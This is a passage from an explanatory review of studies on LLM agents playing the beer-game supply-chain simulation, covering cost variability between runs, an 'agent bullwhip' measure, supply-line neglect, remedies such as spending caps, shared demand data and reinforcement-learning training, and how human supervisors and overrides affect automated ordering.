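| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $2,103 | 52% | $8,912 |

(At one point in their text, the researchers give the range as 26% to 45%, but their own figures for Llama 4 Maverick work out at 52%.)

A firm using GPT-5 mini could therefore pay more than twice the expected cost, even if nothing about its customers or suppliers had changed. Models with lower average costs aren't always more consistent. In the 20-week games, GPT-4o mini was the most consistent model, with a standard deviation of 13% of its average cost, compared with 46% for Llama 4 Maverick. But GPT-4o mini's average cost was more than three times as high, so the two standard deviations were almost the same in dollars, at roughly $920 and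 $960.

The agents look more dependable than the students. Across the six included 25-week student teams, the standard deviation of their costs was about 90% of the average, and two teams had higher costs than the worst of the 90 agent runs in the table. However, the student teams differ partly because each has different people, while all 30 runs of a chain use the same agents. Nobody can measure how much a team's cost would vary if the same people played their first game 30 times.

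Long and colleagues argue that firms will want a planning system to make similar recommendations when given the same inputs. A manager can learn that a colleague tends to over-order, and can then adjust for it. This is harder with an agent that orders sensibly in most runs and far too much in a few.

### The agent bullwhip

The researchers call the growth of these differences between runs the "agent bullwhip". They measure it as follows:

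1. Run the same chain many times with the same demand.
2. Pick one stage and one week, and collect the order from every run.
3. Calculate the variance of those orders.
4. Compare it with the variance at the next stage upstream in the same week, and with the variance at the same stage a week later.

Suppose that in week 15 of four runs the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, a variance of 0.5, and the wholesaler orders 6, 8, 8 and 10 cases, a variance of 2. The variance between runs is four times as large one step up the chain. If the wholesaler then orders 5, 7, 9 and 11 cases in week 16, its variance rises to 5, so the variance has also grown over time.

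The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary between weeks of one game, whereas the agent bullwhip concerns how orders for the same week vary between games. A chain can have either without the other. If a fixed rule places the orders at each of the four positions, the same demand produces the same orders in every run. Those orders might swing between zero and 50 cases from week to week, but there would be no agent bullwhip, and a manager who had seen one run would know what to expect in the next.

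Long and colleagues plotted the orders from 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B. In week 15, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences at each stage also tended to grow during the game, so the agents didn't settle into a routine as they gained experience. The researchers show the spread only in box plots and don't report the ratios that define the effect. But Qwen-3 4B was the most consistent of the three newer models, so the plots probably don't exaggerate the problem.

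### Where do the differences come from?

An LLM usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give two different orders in response to the same prompt. Suppose a wholesaler orders eight cases in one run and ten in another. From then on, the two runs have different stocks, backlogs and deliveries, so the agents receive different prompts even if customers order the same amounts.

In practice, demand also varies, and an observer would see both kinds of variation mixed together. Long and colleagues separate them with a standard result from probability theory, the law of total variance:

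order variance = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance between runs with the same demand

The first part comes from demand, because averaging over many runs removes the agents' random choices. The second comes from the agents' own decisions. For example, suppose that a factory faces two equally likely patterns of demand and that we run the chain twice with each:

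| | Order in run 1 | Order in run 2 | Average | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Rising demand | 14 | 22 | 18 | 16 |

The factory's average orders under the two patterns of demand, 8 and 18, have a variance of 25, which is due to demand. The variances between runs under the same demand average 10, which is due to the agents. These add up to 35, the variance of all four orders. The agents' part would remain even if the factory's average order were the same under both patterns.

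The researchers then removed the first part by fixing customer demand at four cases a week. Orders still differed between runs. The differences were modest near the retailer and larger upstream and in later weeks. Because demand was constant, they could only have started with the agents.

The result resembles what Croson and colleagues found in their experiments with constant demand, but their players knew that demand would never change. The prompt that Long and colleagues published doesn't include this information, so an agent that orders a little extra as a precaution isn't necessarily making a mistake. But this doesn't explain why the agent takes the precaution in some runs and not in others.

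### How one extra case travels up the chain

Long and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why random differences grow. Each stage follows an order-up-to rule, with a target based on its forecast of incoming orders, but sometimes randomly sets that target a little too high or too low. The researchers claim only that the model shows how such errors can spread, not that LLMs follow this rule.

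Suppose that customers buy exactly eight cases a week. Each stage moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards the latest order and aims to have three weeks' expected orders in stock and on the way. One week, the retailer sets its target one case too high, so it orders nine. The next week it returns to the right target, finds that it has one case too many, and orders seven. Nobody else makes a mistake. Applying the model's equations gives these orders, with each stage reacting one week after its customer:

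| | First order affected | Following week's order |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Wholesaler | 9.6 | 6.3 |
| Distributor | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Factory | 12.1 | 3.0 |

When the wholesaler receives the order for nine cases, it raises its forecast by 0.2 and its target by 0.6, so it orders the nine cases it has to replace plus another 0.6. The distributor then adds to this already oversized order in the same way. A one-case error at the retailer moves the factory's orders up four cases and then down five.

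In reality, every stage can slip in any week. The model gives a lower limit for the resulting variance. If each stage's target has a random error with variance σ², the variance of orders at stage k (counting from the retailer) due to the agents' decisions is at least:

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

Here Γ is the amount by which each stage multiplies the variance of the orders it receives, when those orders are independent from week to week. It depends on the forecast and the target:

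Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here λ is the fraction by which the forecast moves towards the latest order, and θ is the number of weeks of expected orders in the target. With λ = 0.2 and θ = 3, as in the example, Γ is 2.6. The formula begins with a factor of 2 because each slip raises one order and lowers another.

If the typical slip is one case (σ² = 1), the variance of orders is 2 at the retailer and at least 7.2 at the wholesaler, 20.7 at the distributor and 55.9 at the factory. The factory's orders have a standard deviation of at least 7.5 cases a week, even though demand never changes and each stage's slips are small.

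The model also shows why a cautious forecast is only a partial cure. As λ approaches zero, Γ approaches 1, and the chain hardly amplifies demand. But each of the four stages still adds its own slips, so the factory's variance would be about 8 instead of 2.

The formula assumes that slips at different stages and in different weeks are unrelated. This may not hold for four copies of the same LLM, which could easily misread similar situations in similar ways. The model also doesn't fully explain the growth over time. With the settings above, almost all of the growth in the model happens within the first five weeks. If orders keep diverging for much longer, the agents are probably doing something the model leaves out. For example, an agent that takes too little account of its supply line would react repeatedly to the same late delivery.

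### Do the agents forget what they have ordered?

Long and colleagues write that untrained agents sometimes neglect their supply line, but they don't estimate a supply-line weight β. Their agents may also not have known how much beer was on its way. The basic prompt shows the agent its last order and last delivery, and mentions the supply line only as an optional extra. An agent that receives nothing else can't work out the amount, because beer takes several weeks to arrive.

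Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. They modelled their games on Croson and Donohue's experiments, with the same random customer demand. Each chain started with 12 cases at every stage and ran for 20 weeks, and they repeated each setup 32 times. They used two models that answer without a separate reasoning step (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1) and two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5).

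They tested for neglect of the supply line by estimating how much each agent cut its orders when it had more stock and when it had more beer on order. If an extra case in stock reduces an agent's order by 0.3 cases and an extra case on order reduces it by 0.1, the agent is counting a third of its supply line, like Sterman's average player.

The agents gave the supply line less weight than their stock in all 24 tested combinations of model, team and information, including those with teams made up entirely of GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. Each result was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

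Jiang and colleagues' sign test shows the direction of the bias but not its size, because it only counts how many of the 128 agents in each setup underweight the supply line. The result would reach that level of significance if about two-thirds of them did so, whether they counted 10% of the supply line or 90%. The estimates for individual agents must also be rough, since the equation has six coefficients and each agent placed only 20 orders.

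Judging by the costs, any neglect did limited damage. Keeping 12 cases at each of the four stages for 20 weeks would cost $480. Teams of agents running the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 averaged $487 and $567, compared with $751 for DeepSeek-V3 and $642 for GPT-4.1. Orders became more variable up the chain with every model, but the swings were fairly small with the reasoning models.

Jiang and colleagues also trained two sets of agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, without using any text about how people behave. Both sets gave the supply line too little weight, as the LLMs did. A simple fixed rule did not, so the test doesn't find neglect in every case. The LLMs may therefore not have learned the bias from human writing, and some of the apparent human bias may be a common result of learning to order from local information.

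In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found a different mistake with deliveries. An LLM agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a long time, ordering goods by email and restocking the machine when they arrive. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, and some of these began when an agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one run, an agent tried to stock the machine with goods that were still on the way because it believed they had arrived.

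This is almost the opposite of neglecting the supply line, and it can leave the machine empty because the agent acts as if it already has stock.

### One better agent in a weak team

Jiang and colleagues also tested mixed teams of one reasoning model and three of the simpler ones. With the reasoning model as the retailer, the team did somewhat better than four simpler models. Putting it at any other stage lowered that stage's own costs but raised the whole team's costs. Teams made up entirely of reasoning models did best.

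The researchers call this self-interested behavior, which seems a little unfair because the prompt told the agents to minimise cost and to decide based only on their own stage. An agent that follows this instruction well may protect itself from shortages by ordering in ways that make its supplier's job harder. The researchers report the cost differences as averages, without a significance test, so the exact effect of each position is uncertain.

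The retailer is a natural place for a better agent to help, because it sees customer demand directly and its orders affect every other stage. A better agent at the factory receives orders that three other agents have already distorted, much as the Suds factory player did in Sterman's experiment.

Good judgement in a simpler task doesn't guarantee good results in a chain either. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five LLMs on several inventory problems, including the beer game and the "newsvendor" problem, in which a seller orders once, before knowing demand, and unsold goods are worthless at the end of the day. If a newspaper costs $1 and sells for $4, missing a sale costs $3 and an unsold copy costs $1, so the seller should order enough to meet demand on three days out of four. If demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, that means ordering 75 copies.

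People tend to order too close to average demand. For example, someone who starts from the average of 50 and moves only halfway to the right answer orders about 62. People also tend to chase demand, ordering more after a busy day even when one day's sales don't help predict the next day's. Zhao and colleagues found similar biases in most of the models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite largely avoided them in the newsvendor problem, but the researchers call the two models' results on the bullwhip effect "disappointing".

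The newsvendor problem has no supply line and no partners, so a model can solve it with one calculation. In the beer game, the right order also depends on what is already on its way and on how three other agents will respond. AIM-Bench measures how much orders vary from stage to stage, and we can't tell from that measure which of these difficulties caused the models to do poorly.

### Are LLM agents like human players?

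Some researchers hope to use LLMs as cheap substitutes for people in experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave 11 models the instructions from nine published experiments on business decisions. The models often produced the same results as people, especially when each decision involved only one person. But only two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, reproduced Croson and Donohue's finding that orders become steadier when players can see everyone's stock.

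This evidence that LLMs don't play the beer game as people do is weaker than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues counted a result only if it was significant at the 1% level. Croson and Donohue's own result, with a reported p-value of 0.028, would not have counted. Neither would two later repetitions with people, at the University of Texas at Dallas and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for which Jiang and colleagues give p-values of 0.221 and 0.048.

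Zhang and colleagues also compared the whole range of answers from each model with the range from people, which is more informative than testing for an average effect. The two ranges differed substantially for every model. For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the closest overall, most of the gap in the beer game came from how widely orders were spread. This may be partly because the model often repeated the same quantity, citing uncertainty in its written reasoning, whereas people kept adjusting their orders.

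Jiang and colleagues' figures show what the difference in spread looks like. The table gives the variance of players' orders when they could see only their own stage:

| | Median variance | Average variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 31 |
| People, Texas | 20.5 | 8,434 |
| People, Wisconsin | 30.9 | 1,148 |

The median person in Texas ordered about as steadily as the median DeepSeek-V3 agent and slightly more steadily than the median GPT-4.1 agent. The averages are far apart because a few people placed enormous orders, like the wholesaler in Croson and colleagues' experiment who ordered 30,000 cases. None of the LLM agents in this study did anything comparable. In both this comparison and the Georgia Tech one, much of the agents' advantage comes from a few people playing disastrously.

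Because the agents vary less than people do, a researcher who uses LLMs to predict how people will manage a supply chain would miss the worst cases. A firm that uses them to place orders would avoid most of those cases, but the agents still vary too much to depend on, since a bad run could cost the firm twice what it expected.

Reasoning models generally did better than simpler models from the same developers. GPT-5 mini's costs in the game were 70% lower than GPT-4o mini's in Long and colleagues' study, and DeepSeek-R1's were 35% lower than DeepSeek-V3's in Jiang and colleagues'. But GPT-5's costs were only 12% lower than GPT-4.1's. The newest models in these studies came out in the summer of 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how later models would perform. A better model may make smaller or less frequent mistakes, but as long as its orders vary at all from run to run, a supply chain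 like the one in Long and colleagues' model will amplify that variation as orders pass up to the factory.

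## What makes a chain of AI agents steadier?

The simplest way to stop an agent from placing an enormous order is to limit what it can spend. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget, and no order could exceed the money left. In other runs they shared customer demand with the agents or reworded their goal. The table gives the average cost of a 20-week game:

| | No help | Spending cap | Current demand shared | Cap and demand | Reworded goal |
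|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | $4,383 | – | $3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | $1,765 | $1,596 | $2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 | $1,559 | $1,063 | $1,758 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $708 | $678 | $652 | $1,236 |

The cap cut costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 25% for GPT-5 mini. It stops an agent that runs out of stock from ordering far too much, so the agent's supplier doesn't face a sudden surge in orders. Qwen-3 4B, the strongest model, saved only 3%, presumably because it had less over-ordering to prevent. That 3% could also be due to chance. If Qwen's costs vary as much between 20-week runs as between 25-week runs, an average over 30 runs is uncertain by about 5%.

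The cap helped the same model much more in 25-week games. It lowered the average cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%, and the standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 12%. One likely reason is that costs rise sharply late in the game, which is also when a limit on total spending takes effect, because an agent has by then used up most of its money. For all three newer models, a 25-week game costs roughly twice as much on average as a 20-week game, so the last five weeks cost about as much as the first 20. The comparison is less certain because it is unclear which Qwen model produced the 20-week figures.

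In the 25-week games, the limit was twice total customer demand. Customers bought 184 cases, so an agent could order up to 368 if each case used one unit of budget. An agent could still order 300 cases in week 5 and have at most 68 left for the rest of the game. The researchers also knew in advance how much customers would buy. A firm has to guess, and if demand triples, a cap of twice the expected demand will cause a shortage. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose limit gives little protection and a tight one can block a sensible response to a real change.

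### What to tell the agents

Long and colleagues added a central agent for the runs with shared data. It could see the whole chain and passed on selected information, but placed no orders. When it told every stage what customers had bought that week, costs fell for all four models, by 7% to 38%. Without this information, upstream agents have to infer demand from orders that other agents have already distorted.

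When GPT-4o mini was given five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied, its costs fell by 69% to $2,171, which is below the student average. But the newer models did worse with the history than with current demand alone. Long and colleagues think the extra material distracted them, though they don't report how much worse the models did.

Data on stock and the supply line helped the agents little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The size of the harm is unknown because, again, there are no figures. The result is surprising because neglecting the supply line is the classic mistake in this game, and people's orders became steadier when Croson and Donohue showed them everyone's stock.

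Players who could see such data still neglected their supply lines, though, so the contrast with people is smaller than it looks. Any number in a prompt can change an LLM's answer, whereas a person can ignore a number without harm. An agent that reads "32 cases on order" might take them for late deliveries and order more, or count them as stock it can already sell. Comparing the agents' supply-line weight β with and without the extra data would show whether either happens.

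Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, found that sharing information does help AI agents. They ran teams of DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5 32B or Llama 3.1 8B for 20 weeks, 32 times in each setup. The agents shared information with nobody, with the whole chain, or only within one pair of neighbors. Sharing significantly reduced the variance of orders in every setup. The researchers describe the benefit of sharing within one pair as comparable to that of full sharing, but don't report the size of either. This study and the one by Long and colleagues used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

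Jiang and colleagues also took a team of four Llama agents and replaced the two that shared information with DeepSeek or Qwen agents. The variance of the mixed team's orders was then close to that of an all-Qwen team. In the same group's other study, a single better agent usually raised the team's costs. The new result may differ because there were two better agents, because they shared information, or because steadier orders don't always mean lower costs.

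The wording of the prompt also affects costs, but not predictably. Long and colleagues changed the goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. Among newer models, costs fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick but rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen-3 4B, although Long and colleagues describe the effect on these models as negligible. A firm that changes its prompt would therefore need to test the whole chain again.

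*Socratic Iterative Reasoning* (Boussioux, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more laborious way to write the prompt, in which a person guides the model through a structured dialogue and refines its instructions over several rounds. In 36-week games, this made GPT-4o's orders less variable and lowered its costs, especially at the distributor and factory. It also worked better than two standard techniques, letting the model look up reference material and asking it to reason step by step. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may gain less.

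### Asking the same agent 100 times

Since an LLM chooses its words partly at random, another remedy is to ask the model for each order several times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order. Orders still differed widely between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

They conclude that the model's ordering rule is at fault, not just randomness in its choice of words. If a model overreacts to backlogs or doesn't account for what is on order, most of the 100 answers will contain the same mistake, and so will the answer chosen by vote.

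This explains why the orders stay bad, but not why they still differ between runs. A bad rule applied consistently would produce the same bad orders every time. Votes on the same prompt can come out differently only if the model's answers are fairly evenly split, which could easily happen if the model has no settled rule. Suppose that 55% of its answers are to order eight cases and 45% are to order 16. A vote of 10 picks eight about 62% of the time, and a vote of 100 about 84% of the time. The four agents place 100 orders in a 25-week game, so two runs have many chances to diverge even with the larger vote.

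The chain also amplifies whatever differences remain. In the simplified model from the previous section, random errors with a variance of one in each stage's target gave the factory's orders a variance of at least 56. Voting would have to cut the variance of every stage's errors by a factor of 56 to bring that lower limit down to one.

### Training on whole games

Long and colleagues then changed the model itself. They trained Qwen-3 4B further by reinforcement learning, with a method called group relative policy optimization:

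1. Copies of the model play a batch of complete games, with one copy at each stage.
2. For every order, a program adds up the costs of that stage from that week to the end of the game.
3. The program compares this total with the same stage's costs from the same week onwards in the other games.
4. It adjusts the model to make orders that led to lower costs more likely and orders that led to higher costs less likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its original behavior.
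5. The adjusted model plays a new batch.

The score for an order is:

(average cost across the batch − cost in this game) ÷ standard deviation across the batch

For example, if the wholesaler's costs from week 10 to the end of the game are $100, $200 and $300 in three games, its orders in that week score about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Counting costs to the end matters because an excessive order doesn't raise the wholesaler's costs until the beer arrives.

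During training, customer demand varied randomly around an average that changed from game to game. The researchers then tested the model on the usual step from four cases to eight, so it can't have learned that pattern from the training games. The table compares the trained model with the untrained one, with and without a spending cap, over 30 games of 25 weeks:

| | Average cost | Standard deviation ÷ average | Worst run |
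|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Trained | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Even the worst run of the trained model cost less than the best student team's game, at $1,582.50. None of its orders reached 100 cases, although it had no spending limit. The model could still improve, since keeping 12 cases at every stage for 25 weeks would cost only $600.

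The cap achieved about 85% of the training's reduction in the worst run, but only 55% of the training's reduction in the average. This makes sense if the cap mainly blocks extreme orders, while training also improves ordinary ones. Adding a cap to the trained model helped only a little.

Some of the improvement attributed to training may come from better information. Long and colleagues list beer on order among the information the agents receive during training, but the basic prompt includes it only as an option, so the untrained agents may not have had it. The training games also seem to have used the same costs and delays as the test, so the results don't show how the model would manage a chain with different ones.

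### Training each stage separately

Separate firms might each want to train an agent on their own costs. Long and colleagues tested this by training four models, one for each stage. Compared with runs without this training, orders varied slightly less between runs, but extreme orders still appeared in later weeks and the average cost was higher.

The successful training scored each order by the stage's own costs, even though the researchers argue that agents that minimise their own costs don't learn to coordinate. They had tried scoring orders by the whole team's cost, but it worked less well.

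The clearest difference is therefore that the successful method trained one model on all four positions. Each separately trained model learned from only one position, while its three partners were also changing how they ordered. This could make learning harder even if every model were trained to minimize the team's total cost. Training four separate models that way would help show whether the scoring or the separate training caused the failure.

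Agents can also coordinate by letting one of them order for everybody. In *The Collaboration Paradox*, Dhar (2025) simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer, with the manufacturer's agent ordering for the whole chain. The early versions often met less than 5% of customer demand, while a chain with fixed ordering rules met 11% or 12%. Dhar presents this as a paradox of collaboration between AI agents, in which the manufacturer hoards stock.

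The study isn't good evidence about how LLMs collaborate, because the hoarding came from a mistake in the program. The retailer no longer placed orders, and the code had no instruction for the manufacturer to send it any goods. The same mistake can leave a retailer without stock in ordinary software. In a later experiment on responses to a transport delay, Dhar also simulated part of the language model's work, using a Python function to extract ready-made settings from a stored text and fixed rules in place of a panel of AI experts.

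### Ordering part of the gap

A chain can also become steadier if each stage corrects a shortage gradually. Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect*, used control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to keep machines stable, to analyse this rule:

order = forecast + ¼ × (target stock − stock) + ¼ × (target supply line − supply line)

An order-up-to rule adds both gaps to the order in full. The smoothing rule still counts every case on order, but spreads the correction over several weeks. In Sterman's rule, this corresponds to an α of 0.25 and a β of 1. The Suds factory player, who damped the distributor's swings, had similar settings (0.35 and 1.05).

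If demand is random and independent from week to week, orders under the smoothing rule have 0.42 times the variance of demand. For an order-up-to rule with the same forecast, the ratio calculated by formula is 2.44. In a test on daily shipments of a consumer product, the ratios were 0.74 and 2.05. The smoothing rule reduces variance less when high demand tends to follow high demand. Its own orders have this pattern, so four stages in a row wouldn't each achieve the full reduction.

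Steadier orders make recovery slower. In the earlier example, a factory is 12 cases short, with steady demand and a three-week delay. If it orders the whole gap at once and counts its supply line, stock is back on target in week 4. With the smoothing rule, the largest extra order is three cases instead of 12, but stock is still nine cases short in week 4 and takes until week 12 to come within one case of the target. A factory using the rule therefore has to carry more stock beforehand or risk running out.

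Dejonckheere and colleagues therefore recommend weighing the cost of stock and shortages against the cost of changing production. In the beer game, where changing production is free, a stage that already counts its supply line and has a reliable supplier gains little from smoothing its own orders.

Smoothing should also reduce the effect of an agent's random errors. In Long and colleagues' model, an agent that sets its target one case too high orders one case too many, then one too few. If it ordered only a quarter of the gap, the same error would add a quarter of a case. In general, if errors in the target have variance σ² and the agent orders a fraction α of the gap, its own errors give its orders a variance of:

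2α²σ² ÷ (2 − α)

This is 2σ² when α = 1 and σ²/14 when α = 0.25, a 28-fold reduction. A firm could let an LLM propose the target and use a line of code to order a quarter of the gap. Dejonckheere and colleagues studied formulas rather than LLMs, so this is still an untested prediction.

### What separate firms would need

A company that owns the whole chain could use any of these remedies, but separate firms would find some of them difficult. Joint training requires records of orders and costs from every stage, and a model that the firms can modify. Long and colleagues point out that firms can't retrain closed models such as GPT themselves. Even with an open model, all the firms would have to agree to use the same one.

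Sharing customer demand is technically easier, but the retailer has to reveal its sales to companies that may also supply its competitors. Jiang and colleagues say full sharing is often impractical because of leaks and lack of trust. If their result for pairs holds up, two neighboring companies that trust each other could get some of the benefit without waiting for the rest of the chain to share its data too.

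A firm can impose a spending cap without anyone's permission. But all four agents had a cap in the experiments, so the results don't show how much one firm would gain from a cap if its partners had none.

A firm can also smooth its orders alone, using only its own data. It then pays for the extra stock or the shortages, while much of the benefit goes to its supplier, who might have to offer a lower price in return for steady orders.

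## What does the game predict for a person who supervises automated ordering agents?

A player in the beer game has to place an order every week, whereas a supervisor of ordering agents watches a program place the orders and can leave it alone. A supervisor who does step in can overrule a single order, change the agent's stock target or instructions, cap its spending, or stop it. Because supervisors didn't place the orders already on their way, they may be even more likely than players to forget them.

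How much we can learn from the game depends on the supervisor's responsibilities. The simplest job is supervising the agent at one stage whose supplier always delivers on time. This is like running the factory in the game. The supervisor changes something, waits for the delivery delay to pass, and sees the result.

Supervision gets harder when the supplier and the customer are separate firms with their own agents. If the supervisor raises a target, the extra orders may empty the supplier's stockroom. The supplier's agent reacts, and weeks later the supervisor sees late deliveries that look like somebody else's failure. The supervisor faces coordination risk, as human players do, and another firm can also change its model or prompt without telling anyone.

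A person who oversees the whole chain, perhaps for a company that owns all four stages, can see every agent's orders and change every agent's rule. This person could stop the swings at their source after finding it. The beer game has no such role, so its predictions are least certain for this person.

### How much ordering do firms leave to AI agents?

Accounts from 2026 suggest that most firms are far from having agents run their supply chains. Long and colleagues write that most uses of LLMs in supply chains have involved a single model doing one job, such as forecasting demand or deciding when to restock. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the core of modern inventory management as software that recommends an order and a person who accepts, adjusts or overrides it. The software they describe uses a conventional inventory formula, not a language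 model.

Some firms use AI agents to deal with suppliers. According to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), the software company PactumAI automates many of Walmart's negotiations with its suppliers. However, negotiating terms is a different task from deciding how much to buy each week.

These are background remarks in research papers, not surveys. They don't show how many firms let an agent place orders without approval, or how large an order must be before a person has to approve it.

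In their article for managers, Long and colleagues recommend starting with small pilots that firmly limit what the agents can do. A company that already has a digital twin, meaning a simulation of its supply chain, can test the agents there first. Long and colleagues expect the role of supply chain leaders to shift "from operator to orchestrator". Their experiments tested the agents without anyone in the orchestrator's role, so they don't show what a supervisor would add.

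### Four predictions

If supervisors make the same mistakes as players, four things should happen:

1. **Supervisors will intervene again before their first intervention has taken effect.** This is false if they hold back while a change is pending. For example, a supervisor who raised the target by ten cases last week should want a further increase about ten cases smaller than someone who sees the same stock but has changed nothing.
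2. **When orders swing, supervisors will blame customer demand or the most visible agent.** This is false if they usually pick out the agent, or the connection between agents, whose correction would do most to steady the chain.
3. **Supervisors will ask for better forecasts.** This is false if most of them would rather know what is on order, or how the other agents respond to shortages.
4. **Supervisors will approve agents on the basis of tests run alone.** This is false if most of them insist on seeing the agent work with the rest of the chain.

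The prediction about repeated intervention has the best support from the game, because people neglected their supply lines even when they knew the right rule and had three reliable computer partners. But those people had to enter an order every week, whereas a supervisor can leave the agents alone, and a busy one often will. The prediction could therefore fail because supervisors don't intervene much.

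The predictions about blame and forecasts rest mainly on what players say after a game, which is weaker evidence. The prediction about approval extrapolates further from the game, since players never choose their partners. It assumes that people who judge their own ordering rule without considering the other stages will judge an agent's rule the same way.

### Raising the target three times

The factory from the earlier example is 12 cases short, has steady demand of four cases a week and waits three weeks for new beer. Its agent counts the whole supply line and orders the full shortfall at once (α = β = 1).

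Now suppose that the agent has a supervisor whose screen shows only stock on hand. In week 1 the supervisor sees a shortage of 12 cases and raises the target by 12. Stock is no higher in week 2 or week 3, so the supervisor raises the target by 12 each time. The table gives stock and the target relative to the original target:

| Week | Stock (agent alone) | Extra order | Target (supervised) | Stock | Extra order |
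|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | 12 | +12 | −12 | 24 |
| 2 | −12 | 0 | +24 | −12 | 12 |
| 3 | −12 | 0 | +36 | −12 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +36 | +12 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | +36 | +24 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | +36 | +36 | 0 |

The supervised agent orders 48 extra cases for a shortage of 12. The agent correctly orders 12 on its own, and the supervisor adds the other 36, which is what a player who ignores the supply line would order. The supervisor has therefore restored the error that the agent avoided. Nothing in the agent's records would look wrong, because it meets every target it receives.

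The surplus also stays until the supervisor acts. If the supervisor cancels all three increases in week 7, the agent orders nothing for nine weeks while customers buy the 36 surplus cases. If the supervisor instead lowers the target each week by the surplus on the screen, the cuts in weeks 4 to 6 will be 12, 24 and 36 cases, which add up to 72, twice the surplus.

The example assumes a supervisor who reacts to the whole shortage every week. A supervisor who reacted to only a quarter of it, like Sterman's average player, would raise the target by about nine cases over the three weeks instead of 36.

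How the supervisor intervenes also matters. Suppose the supervisor leaves the target alone and adds 12 cases to the agent's order in week 1 only. The agent counts those cases the following week, orders nothing for three weeks, and has stock back on target in week 7. An agent that counts its supply line can therefore correct a mistaken order but not a mistaken target. The supplier suffers either way, since it receives an order for 28 cases followed by three weeks of nothing.

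A firm could require supervisors to wait for the first delivery before changing a target again. In the example, this would reduce the surplus from 36 cases to 12. But a supervisor who learns of a real emergency in week 2 would need a way around the rule. Showing the supply line on the screen is simpler, but it may not be enough, because players in several experiments neglected supply lines that the computer displayed.

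### When people overrule an ordering agent

Baek and colleagues tested people above an LLM ordering agent, though at a single stage. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of products with real demand histories. Each participant played up to three products, with a different way of working for each. The table also includes two automated versions without a person. The score is profit on a standardised scale:

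| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| LLM agent, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the LLM agent and the formula | 0.534 |
| LLM agent, with written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who had the final say on every order scored about 11% higher than the agent did alone. People who could only give guidance every four periods scored slightly lower than the agent on average, though the margins of error overlap. The difference between having the final say and giving guidance was statistically significant (p = 0.00012).

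The worked example suggests one possible reason. Guidance, like a raised target, stays in the agent's instructions after the situation has changed. An overruled order affects one period, and the agent can allow for it in the next. But the people giving guidance also had fewer chances to act, and the agent may have misunderstood what they wrote. Baek and colleagues think a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or even reverse the gap.

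Some overrides drew on knowledge that the agent did not use. One product was a blazer, which sells less in summer. Participants ordered less than the agent recommended in summer and more than it recommended as autumn approached.

For another product, some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as on their way, so its recommendations were too low, and the LLM didn't always detect this. In the later periods, participants ordered considerably more than the LLM recommended.

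Counting the whole supply line is a mistake when some of the beer in it has been lost. If 12 cases have disappeared in transit, an agent with β = 1 will keep counting them as on order and stay 12 cases short. A supervisor can fix this by raising the target by 12, although the same action caused the trouble in the worked example. The two situations look identical on the screen for the first three weeks. In week 4 the beer either arrives or doesn't, so a supervisor who checks for the delivery before acting can respond correctly in both situations.

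The lost orders also make the participants' behavior harder to interpret. Someone who noticed that an order was missing would order more than the agent recommended, but so would someone who ignored the supply line completely. To tell them apart, an experiment would need to include orders that are late but do arrive.

Overrides often rose right after a jump in demand. Baek and colleagues interpret this as people noticing something the LLM had missed. It could also be the familiar habit of chasing demand, and average overrides can't distinguish between the two explanations. The higher profits show that people's overrides helped overall, but not that every kind did.

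Average scores could also rise without anyone and the agent together doing better than the better of the two alone. Weak players might follow the agent while strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same product both with and without the LLM, so Baek and colleagues compared the distributions of scores. For example, if the better of a person's own score and the agent's score is 0.5 or less for 70% of people, but only 40% score 0.5 or less when they work with the agent, then at least 30% of people must do better with the agent than either could do alone.

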